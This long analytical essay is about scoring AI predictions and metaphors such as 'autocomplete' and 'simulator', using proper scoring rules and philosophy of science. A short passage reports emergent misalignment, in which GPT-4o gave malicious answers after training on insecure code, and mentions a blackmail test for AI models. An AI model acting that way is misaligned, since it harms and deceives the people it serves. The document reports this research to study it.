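Marcus published seven short predictions for 2024 and later claimed that all seven had come true. In 2025 he asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum about AI and rationality, for a critique. Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two now seemed more correct. The predictions scored 3.25 out of 7 on this test.

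| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's mark |
|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little "moat" (lasting advantage) for any company | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 |

Two of the predictions account for more than half of the gap between 7 and 3.25.

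The dispute over the second prediction is whether the words in brackets define "massive advance" or only give an example. Habryka took "no massive advance" as the claim and marked it false because reasoning models arrived in 2024. OpenAI released o1 that year and published results for o3 in December. Marcus replied that GPT-5 was his explicit yardstick, and that he had taken a risk by saying it wasn't imminent when practically everybody thought it was.

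One reader looked up old prediction markets, which support Marcus on this point. In January 2024, traders put the chance that GPT-5 would come out before 2025 at 76 per cent, but it came out in August 2025. Marcus had also allowed for a disappointing GPT-5, however, so only an impressive one would have proved him wrong, and he took less of a risk than the 76 per cent suggests. Other readers pointed out that on his interpretation the prediction would have depended on what OpenAI chose to call its products.

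The readers also disagreed about whether reasoning models were a massive advance. Some thought these models mattered more than GPT-5 would have, while another called them a distraction for investors. Anyone who grades this item in late 2026 knows how much reasoning models have done since, and will find the doubts harder to take seriously than people did in 2025. It's also unclear whether an advance counts before it is released. OpenAI tested o3 in 2024 but released it in 2025, and one reader noted that the two versions seem to have been different models.

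The fairest solution is to split the item. "No impressive GPT-5 in 2024" is a hit, and a fairly bold one, while "No massive advance of any kind" is probably a miss. One reader showed that Marcus could have avoided the problem by predicting that no system released in 2024 would, through larger-scale training on text, improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

The dispute over "modest lasting corporate adoption" is mostly about the word "lasting". Habryka took the opposite to be that adoption would be either very close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history. He thought the second half was plainly true, since every corporation was trying to put AI into its products. Marcus answered that many companies had tried AI, but "proofs of concept are not adoption", and that surveys had found disappointing returns.

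Habryka's opposite left out the word "lasting", which hurt Marcus. But it replaced "not modest" with two extremes, which helped him, because fast growth that fell short of a record wouldn't have satisfied it. Habryka later explained that he had read the phrase as adoption that is modest and also lasts. He accepted that Marcus had a better case if the phrase meant that only a modest part of the adoption would last, and he agreed that nobody could judge this at the end of the year. A scorer could have written the second meaning as an event to check about now, such as "fewer than half of the companies that start using AI in 2024 will still use it two years later".

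Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and accused Habryka of motivated reasoning. He said one could nitpick almost any set of predictions this way, and that he would respond to a balanced study of his forecasts going back to 1998. He has a point about GPT-5, and some of Habryka's readers took his side. But Habryka himself had said that 4 out of 7 would also be reasonable, and that even 5 wouldn't be completely crazy. If we give Marcus half a point for each of the two disputed items, he gets 4.25.

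The first prediction caused much less trouble because it contained numbers. Habryka counted more than 20 models at GPT-4's level, from over ten companies. Marcus agreed that his range was too low, but asked for credit because only about two such models existed when he made the prediction. They disagree about how much credit a near miss deserves.

Neither man would qualify as a rater under the protocol, since both knew the results and who had made the predictions, and one had made them himself. Habryka's test is still a good one, because writing out the opposite of a prediction shows how many different outcomes a phrase like "very little moat" could fit. The opposite needs to keep every word that matters, so an ally of the forecaster should check it before anyone rates the prediction.

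### The dataset of 2,218 claims

Grading seven predictions took a long post and dozens of comments. In March 2026 David Goldblatt published a dataset that covers Marcus's newsletter since May 2022. Its summary, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, reports that language models extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts and graded them against the evidence as of 2 March. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and did best on specific technical criticisms.

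In an online discussion preserved on Frontpage, Goldblatt reported that the models marked 57 per cent of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported, and 41 per cent of 63 claims about a financial bubble in AI as contradicted. He added that the evidence went most strongly against Marcus's claims that deep learning is "hitting a wall", and that Marcus had made these claims more often as the contradictions accumulated.

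Two pipelines graded the claims. In one, Claude graded all 2,218 claims by its own judgement. In the other, ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents from AI companies, which are a poor source for confirming that those companies' products are unreliable. A further step reconciled the results. Goldblatt reported that the pipelines agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security flaws, and disagreed on borderline cases. No human checked the verdicts.

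In the discussion, one critic asked Goldblatt why the dataset gives a verdict of "supported" to the claim that Tesla misleads customers with names like "Autopilot", potentially causing deaths. Goldblatt mentioned federal investigations and documented crashes, but conceded that the dataset stores neither sources nor reasons for any verdict. He also conceded that having language models judge claims about language models is circular, and said he had no clean answer to this.

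Another critic listed "supported" claims that hardly anyone would dispute or that are matters of opinion, such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Others argued that even enthusiasts accept most of Marcus's smaller claims, such as the claim that chatbots make things up. Claims like these raise the percentage but don't help us choose between his view and a rival one.

Repetition makes an overall percentage even less useful. Suppose a writer repeats one correct complaint in 50 posts and makes five different forecasts that all fail. The writer is right 91 per cent of the time if a scorer counts posts (50 out of 55), but only 17 per cent of the time if the scorer counts distinct claims (one out of six). A scorer should therefore count each group of similar claims once and grade the earliest clear version.

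The dataset could still save a scorer months of reading, because it lists what Marcus said and when. Its verdicts are a first draft, as Goldblatt more or less accepted. To score the autocomplete metaphor, someone would also have to pick out the claims Marcus based on it, which may be a small share of the 2,218.

### How far language models agree as graders

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study from the fact-checking platform Lenz, tested how well language models agree when they grade claims. The researchers gave 997 user-submitted claims to five leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model could search the web and had to choose one of five labels from "True" to "False". All five chose the same label for 37 per cent of the claims. For 23 per cent, at least two models chose labels two or more steps apart, such as "True" and "Mixed". Alpha was 0.77, which indicates decent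 but far from complete agreement.

The models disagreed more when most of them chose a label between "True" and "False", where they were unanimous about one time in ten, compared with about half the time when most chose "True" or "False". Old statements about language models often belong between those two labels, as three of Habryka's seven marks do (0.35, 0.8 and 0.1).

The choice of model also affects how much partial credit a writer gets. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the three middle labels for about 16 per cent of the claims, and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research used them for about 56 per cent. The models' stated confidence doesn't help much in telling good grades from bad ones, since it was 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76 per cent of their answers. The study has no answer key, so it can't show which model grades best.

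Some disagreement comes from the labels. An earlier version of the study offered "Misleading" as one of four choices. A commenter in the discussion of that version, *Five frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of 1k real-world fact-check claims*, pointed to the claim that all almonds grow in California. Four models chose "False" and one chose "Misleading", though they barely disagreed about where almonds grow. Inferred probabilities avoid this problem because the numbers don't overlap.

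### A rater that can't know the result

A language model whose training data end before a result could infer probabilities without hindsight. Human raters can't forget what happened, but an old model with published weights can still be run unchanged. To rate Marcus's predictions for 2024, a scorer could use Llama 3.1, whose training text ends in December 2023 according to Meta. Older models reason worse, but that matters less here because working out what a short text commits its author to takes less skill than deriving new predictions from a metaphor.

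The scorer has to switch off web search. In the Lenz study, the researchers blocked the platform's site wherever they could because it publishes verdicts. The site still appeared among the sources in 39 of about 5,000 runs, and in ten of those the model cited the verdict on the claim it was grading.

The scorer should also test whether the model already knows the results, by comparing its forecasts with old prediction markets. In January 2024, traders put the chance of GPT-5 coming out that year at roughly 70 per cent. A model that gives 5 per cent may well have learned in later training that GPT-5 did not come out in 2024.

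A scorer can also repeat Fischhoff's experiment on the model, with a few hundred runs in which the prompt contains no outcome, the true outcome or a false one. If the inferred probabilities move towards whichever outcome the prompt contains, the model has hindsight bias too, and the scorer has to keep results out of the prompts as carefully as they would keep them from human raters. The model may also recognize Marcus's style and base its answers on his reputation, so a few human raters should grade a sample of the same statements for comparison.

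## Telling a fair revision from an escape

When old statements score badly, the metaphor's users often say that it needs a small change, or that everyone misread it. They may be right. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. They kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit without it.

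Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit, was a reasonable idea because astronomers knew where to look for it and could find that it wasn't there. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, an escape would have been to say that Newton's theory had never applied to Uranus.

### Lakatos and Meehl on rescuing a theory

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that honest thinkers should say in advance what would make them give up their position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls his colleague Lakatos's proposal a radical revision of Popper's criterion for telling science from non-science. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) judges a series of theories, each of which repairs the one before, rather than a single theory. A repair has to keep whatever the old version got right and make new predictions, some of which are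 confirmed. The proposal that Neptune existed passes this test, while the proposal that Vulcan existed fails only the last part, because the planet was never found.

The prediction has to be new, meaning improbable given what people already believed. If we know that one swan is white, predicting that the next one will be white isn't progress. Lakatos most firmly rejects a "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation", which removes a contradiction by changing what the words mean.

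Lakatos also holds that no experiment refutes a theory until somebody has a better one, and he admits that confirming a new prediction may take an indefinite time. Under these rules, someone could defend a failing metaphor for decades.

The psychologist Paul Meehl asked when a theory deserves such patience. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990), he writes the logic of a test roughly as

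$$(T + A_t + A_i + C_p + C_n) \rightarrow (O_1 \supset O_2)$$

$T$ is the theory, $A_t$ the other theories it depends on, and $A_i$ the assumptions about the instruments. $C_p$ is the condition that nothing else interferes, and $C_n$ is the condition that the researchers ran the experiment as described. Together they imply that anyone who observes $O_1$ will also observe $O_2$. If $O_1$ appears without $O_2$, something on the left is false, but we can't deduce which part. Someone who uses the "autocomplete" metaphor can therefore always blame a failed prediction on the prompt or on leaked test items.

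Meehl thinks this is rational only if the theory has "money in the bank", meaning credit from predicting things that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were wrong. A theory of the weather that predicts rain in April gets almost no credit. One that predicts which five days it will rain gets a lot, and still gets some if it is wrong about one day.

The middle reading of "autocomplete", that a model has a lasting bias towards common text, has already made a successful prediction. It implied that accuracy on shift ciphers would peak at 13, the shift that people use most online, and four of the first five models did peak there. If the peak were equally likely to fall on any of the 25 shifts, a given model would peak at 13 only 4 per cent of the time. Because of this success, when OpenAI's o1 later showed no gap between several common and rare tasks, it was reasonable to ask whether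 the tasks had been too easy. The strong reading, that a model has only surface patterns, has no comparable success, so its users are less justified in questioning a test that it fails.

Revising a metaphor is not in itself a sign of weakness. *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recommends treating model building as continuous work, with small falsifications at every step. Someone who changes a metaphor a little every year and records each change is roughly following this advice.

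### Boyd's defence of vague metaphors

The philosopher Richard Boyd argued in 1979 that some scientific metaphors ought to be vague. Sørensen, Thellefsen and Dewi (2021) summarize his idea of a "theory-constitutive" metaphor, which expresses an explanatory claim that scientists can't yet state any other way. These metaphors are open-ended and encourage further research. Boyd's main examples came from psychologists who described the mind as a computer. He considered the comparison of the atom to a miniature solar system a teaching aid, because physicists can state the theory without it.

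On this view, a metaphor can refer to something before anyone can describe it properly. *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (2010), which builds on Boyd's work, counts the flexibility of metaphors as an advantage because the description can change while researchers keep studying the same thing. Demanding an exact definition of "information processing" from the first cognitive psychologists might have stopped a useful line of research.

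Users of "simulator" or "blurry copy" could fairly claim the same protection, since nobody has a complete literal account of what goes on inside a language model. But as long as a metaphor is too open to rule anything out, its users can't count surprising results as successes either. The metaphor should also eventually lead to something more exact, as the idea that training on text leaves a mark led McCoy and colleagues to Bayes' rule and a list of ciphers.

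### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about world politics from 284 experts over about two decades. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he lists seven defences that they used when events went against them. All seven are easy to translate into talk about language models (the examples are invented):

| Defence | What a user of a metaphor might say |
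|---|---|
| The conditions for the test weren't met | "The answers were in the training data." |
| Something from outside interfered | "Nobody could know that companies would spend so much on it." |
| It almost happened | "It only just passed." |
| The timing was off | "Progress will stop, just later than I said." |
| The subject is unpredictable | "You can't forecast this field anyway." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to be too sceptical than too gullible." |
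| Unlikely things sometimes happen | "I never said it was impossible." |

Any of these excuses can be true. Test items do leak, and an event with a probability of 10 per cent should happen one time in ten. But someone who needs that last excuse for three unrelated forecasts is asking us to believe in a one-in-a-thousand coincidence.

Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed endorsed these defences more than experts whose forecasts had come true. That difference is damning, because luck and bad timing must have helped some of the successful forecasters too. He had also asked experts beforehand how much each outcome would change their minds. Those who turned out to be wrong usually changed their minds much less than they had said they would.

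Defences like these can leave everybody feeling right. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that American liberals in the 1980s feared President Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the country could never change. Neither side expected anything like Gorbachev's reforms. Afterwards, conservatives said they had won the Cold War by forcing the Soviets to change, and nearly everyone felt they had been right in some way.

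### Four questions

A scorer can turn all this into four questions to ask about any revision:

1. **What does it newly rule out?** There should be some result, not yet known, that the revised metaphor forbids and the old one allowed. This is Lakatos's requirement.
2. **Would its users have accepted it beforehand?** Imagine showing them the revision a week before the result. If they would have protested that it gave away their whole point, it is a retreat. Old texts often settle this, because many of them already contain the exception.
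3. **Does it excuse only failures?** If leaked test items can explain why a model passed, they can also explain a pass that the metaphor's users had predicted.
4. **Does it drop claims made earlier?** Dropping a claim can be honest, but the scorer still has to enter the old claim as a miss.

A revision can be fair without perfect answers to all four questions. Someone who says "I was wrong about arithmetic, and I now think only planning is out of reach" drops a claim and would have objected to the change a week earlier. The revision is still fair, because the person admits the mistake and still predicts something that models won't be able to do. A bad answer to the question about failures is more serious, because if a metaphor's users count only its successes, no result can count against it. When the answers are mixed, a metaphor with a record of risky predictions that came true deserves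 more patience.

### "Simulator" without simulation

Oliver Habryka, who later graded Marcus's predictions for 2024, reviewed janus's 2022 text on simulators for the forum he runs. He thought that its core thesis was wrong, that it made several wrong predictions, and that it had led people to be confidently wrong. He defined a simulator as something that predicts a system by stepping it forward in time, and he doubted that GPT-4 answers a hard question by simulating the person who wrote the answer.

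He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky. The web may contain a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer started with the primes and multiplied them. A network reading from left to right sees the product first, so to predict the primes it has to factor the product, which is far harder. Repeating the writer's steps won't help, because the writer worked in the opposite direction.

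Zack M. Davis, another writer on the forum, replied that Habryka had missed the point. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and that janus should perhaps have picked another word. But he argued that if you replace "simulator" with a meaningless label, the text still describes how training on prediction copies intelligence out of data, the most surprising development in AI for years. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had sorted future AIs into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, and a language model is none of these.

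Habryka was happy to say "prediction" instead, but then most of the text's sentences no longer made sense to him, because they describe a process that unfolds in time. Other readers answered that the process is the text. Each new token is one step, and the network supplies the rule for the next step, however it works inside. Habryka objected that this fits almost any program that runs in steps, including AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. One defender pointed out that AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, won't go on playing like Carlsen, because it was trained to win rather than to imitate.

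The Carlsen example is the best argument that the revision is fair, because it rules out a possible result. A base model that has read many games should continue a beginner's game badly and a grandmaster's game well. If it played equally well after both openings, the revised metaphor would be wrong. Janus had also written in the old text that a model can imitate people's behaviour convincingly without emulating a brain, so the modest interpretation of what happens inside the network wasn't invented after the criticism.

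The argument that the revision is an escape starts with how little the metaphor still claims. One defender thought the text claimed almost nothing about how the network works. Yet Kulveit and colleagues read the simulator view as explicitly assuming that language models learn models of the world, and much of the metaphor's appeal comes from that assumption. The defender with the Carlsen example also conceded that the metaphor is no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction, though it helps people have larger thoughts.

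It seems fairest to accept the modest reading, which the original text supports, and score it separately from the bolder one. But the modest reading makes the same predictions as "it continues the text", so it can't earn any credit over that plain description. Davis's point about genies and oracles also has some value, but it corrects how people had classified AI and contains no forecast to score.

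### From base models to malicious assistants

The simulator text was about base models, and most people now use assistants. A later essay by a supporter of the metaphor extends it with a small change to a formula. For a base model, the probability of some behaviour $X$ is roughly

$$P(X) \approx P(X \mid \text{training text},\ \text{context})$$

and for an assistant it becomes

$$P(X) \approx P(X \mid \text{training text},\ \text{assistants are common},\ \text{context})$$

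On this account, post-training makes helpful characters much more common, but the others are still there, and the right context can bring them back. The essay then discusses emergent misalignment, the finding that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to all sorts of questions after training on insecure code. It lists three characters who might put security holes into somebody's program without mentioning them: a spy, a security professor's assistant preparing teaching material, and an internet troll with a programming job. The insecure code fits all three, so the model produces a mixture that includes both the professor's assistant, who behaves well outside programming, and the troll, who is horrible everywhere.

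The essay calls this strong evidence that the metaphor is useful and says the result now looks rather obvious. But it concedes that nobody guided by the metaphor found the effect first, although they could have run the experiment at least a year earlier.

The essay's claim to have predicted the rough frequency of the malicious answers doesn't hold up. Let $k$ be how far the training has moved the model from the assistant to the new mixture, and let $t$ be the share of trolls in that mixture. Then the model gives malicious answers at a rate of about

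$$r = k \times t$$

GPT-4o's rate was 20 per cent, which fits $k = 1$ and $t = 0.2$, but also $k = 0.5$ and $t = 0.4$. GPT-4.1's rate of about 50 per cent can be fitted too. Since nobody measured $k$ or $t$ separately, any rate from 0 to 100 per cent would have fitted.

There is still a good case for the extension itself. Shanahan and colleagues had already described an assistant as a character set up by a hidden opening passage, so users of the metaphor would very probably have accepted the extension in advance. It also makes a prediction that could fail. The essay holds that if a behaviour has any chance of appearing, a long enough context can make it almost certain. Anthropic's newer models score zero on the blackmail test. If researchers searched hard through contexts of up to, say, 100,000 tokens and never got one of these models to blackmail anyone, that would count against the revised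 metaphor. The test needs a length limit because supporters could otherwise always ask for a longer context.

The claim that emergent misalignment vindicates the metaphor is much weaker than the extension. The essay lists further results that it says the metaphor predicts, such as that the effect occurs in base models and nearly disappears when the user asks for insecure code, but all of them were already public when the essay appeared. If the model had stayed polite, a supporter could have said that the professor's assistant was the most likely character. The scorer should accept the extension, give it no points for the experiment, and ask its supporters to forecast the next one. For example, they might predict that training on ordinary careless bugs produces less malice than training on security holes, because careless programmers are more common than malicious ones.

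### The object on the moving table

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down. GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this in 2023.

LeCun's prediction was admirably clear because he named the task, the kind of system and the reason, and set no time limit that could excuse a miss. He based it on what text leaves out, a premise he shares with the parrot paper, rather than on comparisons to parrots or phone keyboards. The miss therefore counts against that premise and only indirectly against the metaphors.

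One possible defence is contamination, since the remark became famous and GPT-4 may have trained on text about it. But most of the text behind GPT-4's base model ends in September 2021, four months before the podcast. The defence is still possible, because someone could have added the example in post-training and GPT-4 also learned from images. A scorer can check it by varying the question, for instance by asking about a lamp on a trolley or a cat on a rug that someone drags across the floor.

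LeCun returned to the podcast in March 2024, when chatbots could answer questions like this easily. He still held that they lack a real understanding of the physical world and said that their fluency fools us. This time he compared quantities. A large language model learns from about $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves has seen

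$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{7} \approx 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

which is about fifty times as much.

In LeCun's favour, the table was only an illustration of a broader view, that people learn most of what they know about the world by watching and acting in it. He held that view before GPT-4, so he didn't make it up to explain the answer away. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours and a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table, and that no machine learns these things so quickly. His view can also be tested, since a robot that learned them that quickly after training almost entirely on text would refute it.

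The case against him is that "text contains too little of this" is a much weaker claim than "text doesn't contain this at all". The 2022 version ruled out a correct answer from any text model, however large. The comparison of bytes doesn't rule out any particular answer, because nobody knows how many bytes it takes to learn about tables, and much of what a child sees is repetitive, such as the same wall for hours. If he had meant only the argument from quantity in 2022, he wouldn't have needed to say that GPT-5000 would fail.

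A sensible scorer would record a clear miss for the old claim and enter the claim about robots and driving separately, as a new one. Treating the new claim as what he had said all along would make the revision an escape.

### Reasoning models as a different kind of system

Many people who had called language models parrots had to decide what to say about reasoning models such as o1. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that the parrot was a good metaphor for earlier models but that people should now abandon it. Unlike parrots, the newer models gain information from their own output, because they can test a line of thought, notice a mistake and try again. Kempt and Lavie also worry that the metaphor leads the public to underestimate these systems and their risks.

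They don't think the models reason as people do. In their view, reasoning models lack common sense and any grounding in the world, which makes their reasoning brittle. But they think imitating someone who thinks out loud can itself be a way of reasoning.

The line between the two kinds of system predates o1. In 2020, Bender and Koller limited their claims to systems trained only to predict strings, and reinforcement learning on checked answers is a different kind of training. Kempt and Lavie also cite a mathematical result that a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, can solve strictly more problems when it writes intermediate steps than when it must answer at once. By no longer calling reasoning models parrots, they give up the right to claim credit when one of those models makes a silly mistake.

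The boundary is less sharp than it looks, however. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models, given enough tries at a problem, often solved as many as the versions with reinforcement learning, or more. On that evidence, the training mostly made good solutions more frequent instead of creating a new ability. Many tries can flatter a model, admittedly. One that is right 2 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in 256 tries with probability

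$$1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 0.99$$

and on questions with short answers some of that is guessing. Still, if the ability was partly there before the reinforcement learning, the metaphor was already failing for the base model. GPT-3 had no such training either, and it could add. So "the parrot was right about the early models" is true of some readings and false of the one most people used, on which a model can only repeat what it has read.

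Others use the boundary more loosely. In June 2025 Marcus asked in a headline whether a study by Apple researchers was a knockout blow for large language models. In the study, reasoning models broke down on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where one moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. In July he argued that o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, the kind of hybrid he has long recommended, because they did better when they could run code. A reader who saw only the headlines might conclude that reasoning models count as language models only when they fail.

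That would be a little unfair to Marcus. The models in Apple's puzzles worked without tools, and those he praised in July could write and run programs, so he was comparing two different set-ups. His distinction can be tested, because it implies that models without tools should keep failing. To be fair, he has to apply it to every result. A success without tools, such as OpenAI's gold-level score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, counts against him. If an agent that can run code fails at a task, the failure counts against the hybrid and not only against the network inside it.

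### The Riemann hypothesis and autocomplete

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is an unusually clean test in one respect. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the training data can't have contained a proof. It counts heavily against the strong reading of "autocomplete" and the idea that a parrot can only repeat, though how heavily depends on what Claude and Alpöge each did.

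Someone who calls language models "autocomplete" could adopt Marcus's two reservations, about the human guidance and the apparent lack of new techniques. The reservation about guidance is fair, since a phone keyboard can also help a novelist write a good novel. But it is a revision worth scoring only if it rules something out, such as a model proving an important open theorem with almost no human help. Anyone who makes this revision should say how much help is too much for a proof to count against the metaphor, and then look at what models have proved on their own.

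A proof that uses no new techniques is, in a sense, stitched together from known methods, as the parrot paper would put it, but so are most human proofs. If "stitching" includes combining known methods to settle the most famous problem in mathematics, the word no longer describes a limitation. Probably few users of the metaphor would have agreed in 2021 that a parrot might do this.

A more interesting defence gives the credit to Lean, the language in which Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof. Lean's checker follows strict logical rules and rejects any step that doesn't follow. To see how much this matters, suppose that a program writes all 17 million lines in one go, with one chance in a million of a mistake on each line. The probability that it makes no mistake is

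$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{17{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-17} \approx 4 \times 10^{-8}$$

so even an extraordinarily careful writer would need something to catch the errors. Marcus made an exception in 2022 for language models combined with symbolic systems, and a proof checker certainly is one. Someone who cites the exception isn't inventing it now.

The defence explains why the finished proof has no mistakes, but not how the proof was found. A checker only tests whether a step is valid. It doesn't show which of countless valid steps leads towards the Riemann hypothesis, and a program that typed common phrases into Lean would keep getting error messages. The ideas had to come from Alpöge or Claude.

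Finally, a user can fall back on the weak reading and say that Claude still produced the proof one token at a time. The February 2026 essay defending stochastic parrots had already taken this position, so its author hasn't abandoned an earlier claim, but the position still doesn't rule out any result.

The middle reading needs no revision, because a bias towards common text doesn't rule out proving theorems. It also leads to a new prediction. Mathematicians write checkable proofs in Mizar too, an older language with its own large library but far fewer users today. If a model tries to prove the same theorems in both languages without help from Lean, and with equally good documentation and equally complete libraries, it should make more mistakes in Mizar. If it makes enough mistakes for a difference to show but does equally well in both, the middle reading has failed.

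## Computing a score for a metaphor with several readings

Even after separating fair revisions from escapes, a scorer often has several readings of the same metaphor that predict different things. For example, the middle reading of "autocomplete" allows a language model to prove new theorems, and the strong reading doesn't. To give the metaphor one score, the scorer needs a rule for grading probabilities and a way to combine the readings, so that people can't choose the best one after seeing the results.

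### Grading a probability

The US Weather Bureau's Glenn Brier wanted a score that wouldn't tempt forecasters to say anything other than what they believed. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

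The logarithmic score is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers use the same measure of error when they train a language model to predict the next token. The penalty for a forecast of 80 per cent is 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't.

Both are proper scoring rules. As Gneiting and Raftery (2004) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, forecasters can't expect to improve their score under such rules by stating a probability they don't believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.21. Saying 100 per cent worsens it to 0.30. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, warns against using the absolute difference between $p$ and $o$ instead of the squared difference. With the absolute difference, she could expect 0.42 for being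 honest and a better score, 0.30, for exaggerating.

The two rules differ most on claims that something is impossible. If a forecaster gives an event no chance and it happens, the Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic score is infinite. Under the logarithmic score, LeCun's claim that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn about objects on tables would outweigh any number of good forecasts. A scorer who uses this rule can announce beforehand that "never" counts as 1 per cent, which gives a score of 4.6 if the event happens. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

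A score means little without a baseline. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) lists ten daily forecasts of the chance of rain, and it rained on three of those days. The forecasts scored 0.19 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. Forecasting a 30 per cent chance every day would have scored 0.42. Nobody knows the right constant in advance, so Brier also tried 20 per cent, as if past weather records had suggested it, and got 0.44. The forecaster gets credit for the difference between 0.19 and the baseline score.

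### Ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published ten yes-or-no forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She gave five tasks about an 80 per cent chance that AI could do them by the end of the year, and five harder ones about 20 per cent. Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, reports where they stood on 13 August:

| Category | Task at about 80% | Status | Task at about 20% | Status |
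|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Open |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Open, unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Open |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Open | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Open |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Open, probably yes | Make a ten-hour game as good as an acclaimed one | Open |
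| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Open, ambiguous |

Scoring only the two settled forecasts would be a mistake, because a success can settle a forecast on any day, but a failure settles it only at the deadline, 31 December. Early scores therefore favour whoever was most optimistic about AI. Cotra gets 0.04 on the two settled forecasts, but someone who had given all ten tasks a 99 per cent chance would get a better score, 0.0001.

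A scorer can still work out what is at stake. Each of Cotra's forecasts costs 0.04 if the likelier result happens and 0.64 if the other one does. If $m$ of the ten go against her, her Brier score is

$$0.04 + 0.06\,m$$

She expected about two misses, which would give a score of 0.16. She could miss up to three and still beat a coin's 0.25. If the year had ended on 13 August, the four-minute video would have been a miss, six forecasts would have been right, and three would have been unclear. Her score could have been anywhere from 0.10 to 0.28, so whether she beat the coin would have depended on how the judge ruled on those three.

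The journal paper shows why. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. But Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that several people doubted the agents could explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, and felt the item had been "beaten in spirit". *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so the mathematics is no longer in doubt. A yes is therefore very likely, and would be a miss for Cotra, who had given it 20 per cent.

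The wording of one item also seems to have changed. In a copy of the January post, the item is a win rate comparable to "a top player" of Slay the Spire 2, while the August post specifies a top player with 50 hours of practice. AI had reached neither level in August, but the difference could matter by the deadline. A scorer should use the January wording.

Cotra also forecast some quantities, which show why a score needs a baseline. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She predicted 169, which follows the trend, so her forecast can't score better than a baseline that assumes the trend continues. Her software forecast was slightly above the trend. It was for the length of task that the best model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. As Cotra (2026) explains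 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she predicted 24. By early March the estimate had reached about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error.

"The trend continues" can be ambiguous. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which turned out to be right. A scorer should therefore say in advance which years define the trend.

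Another possible baseline is the median answer in a survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the forecasts of 421 people. They gave chances of 60, 30 and 65 per cent that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for biological and similar weapons, and for model autonomy. All three went up, so the median forecasts score

$$\frac{0.40^2 + 0.70^2 + 0.35^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

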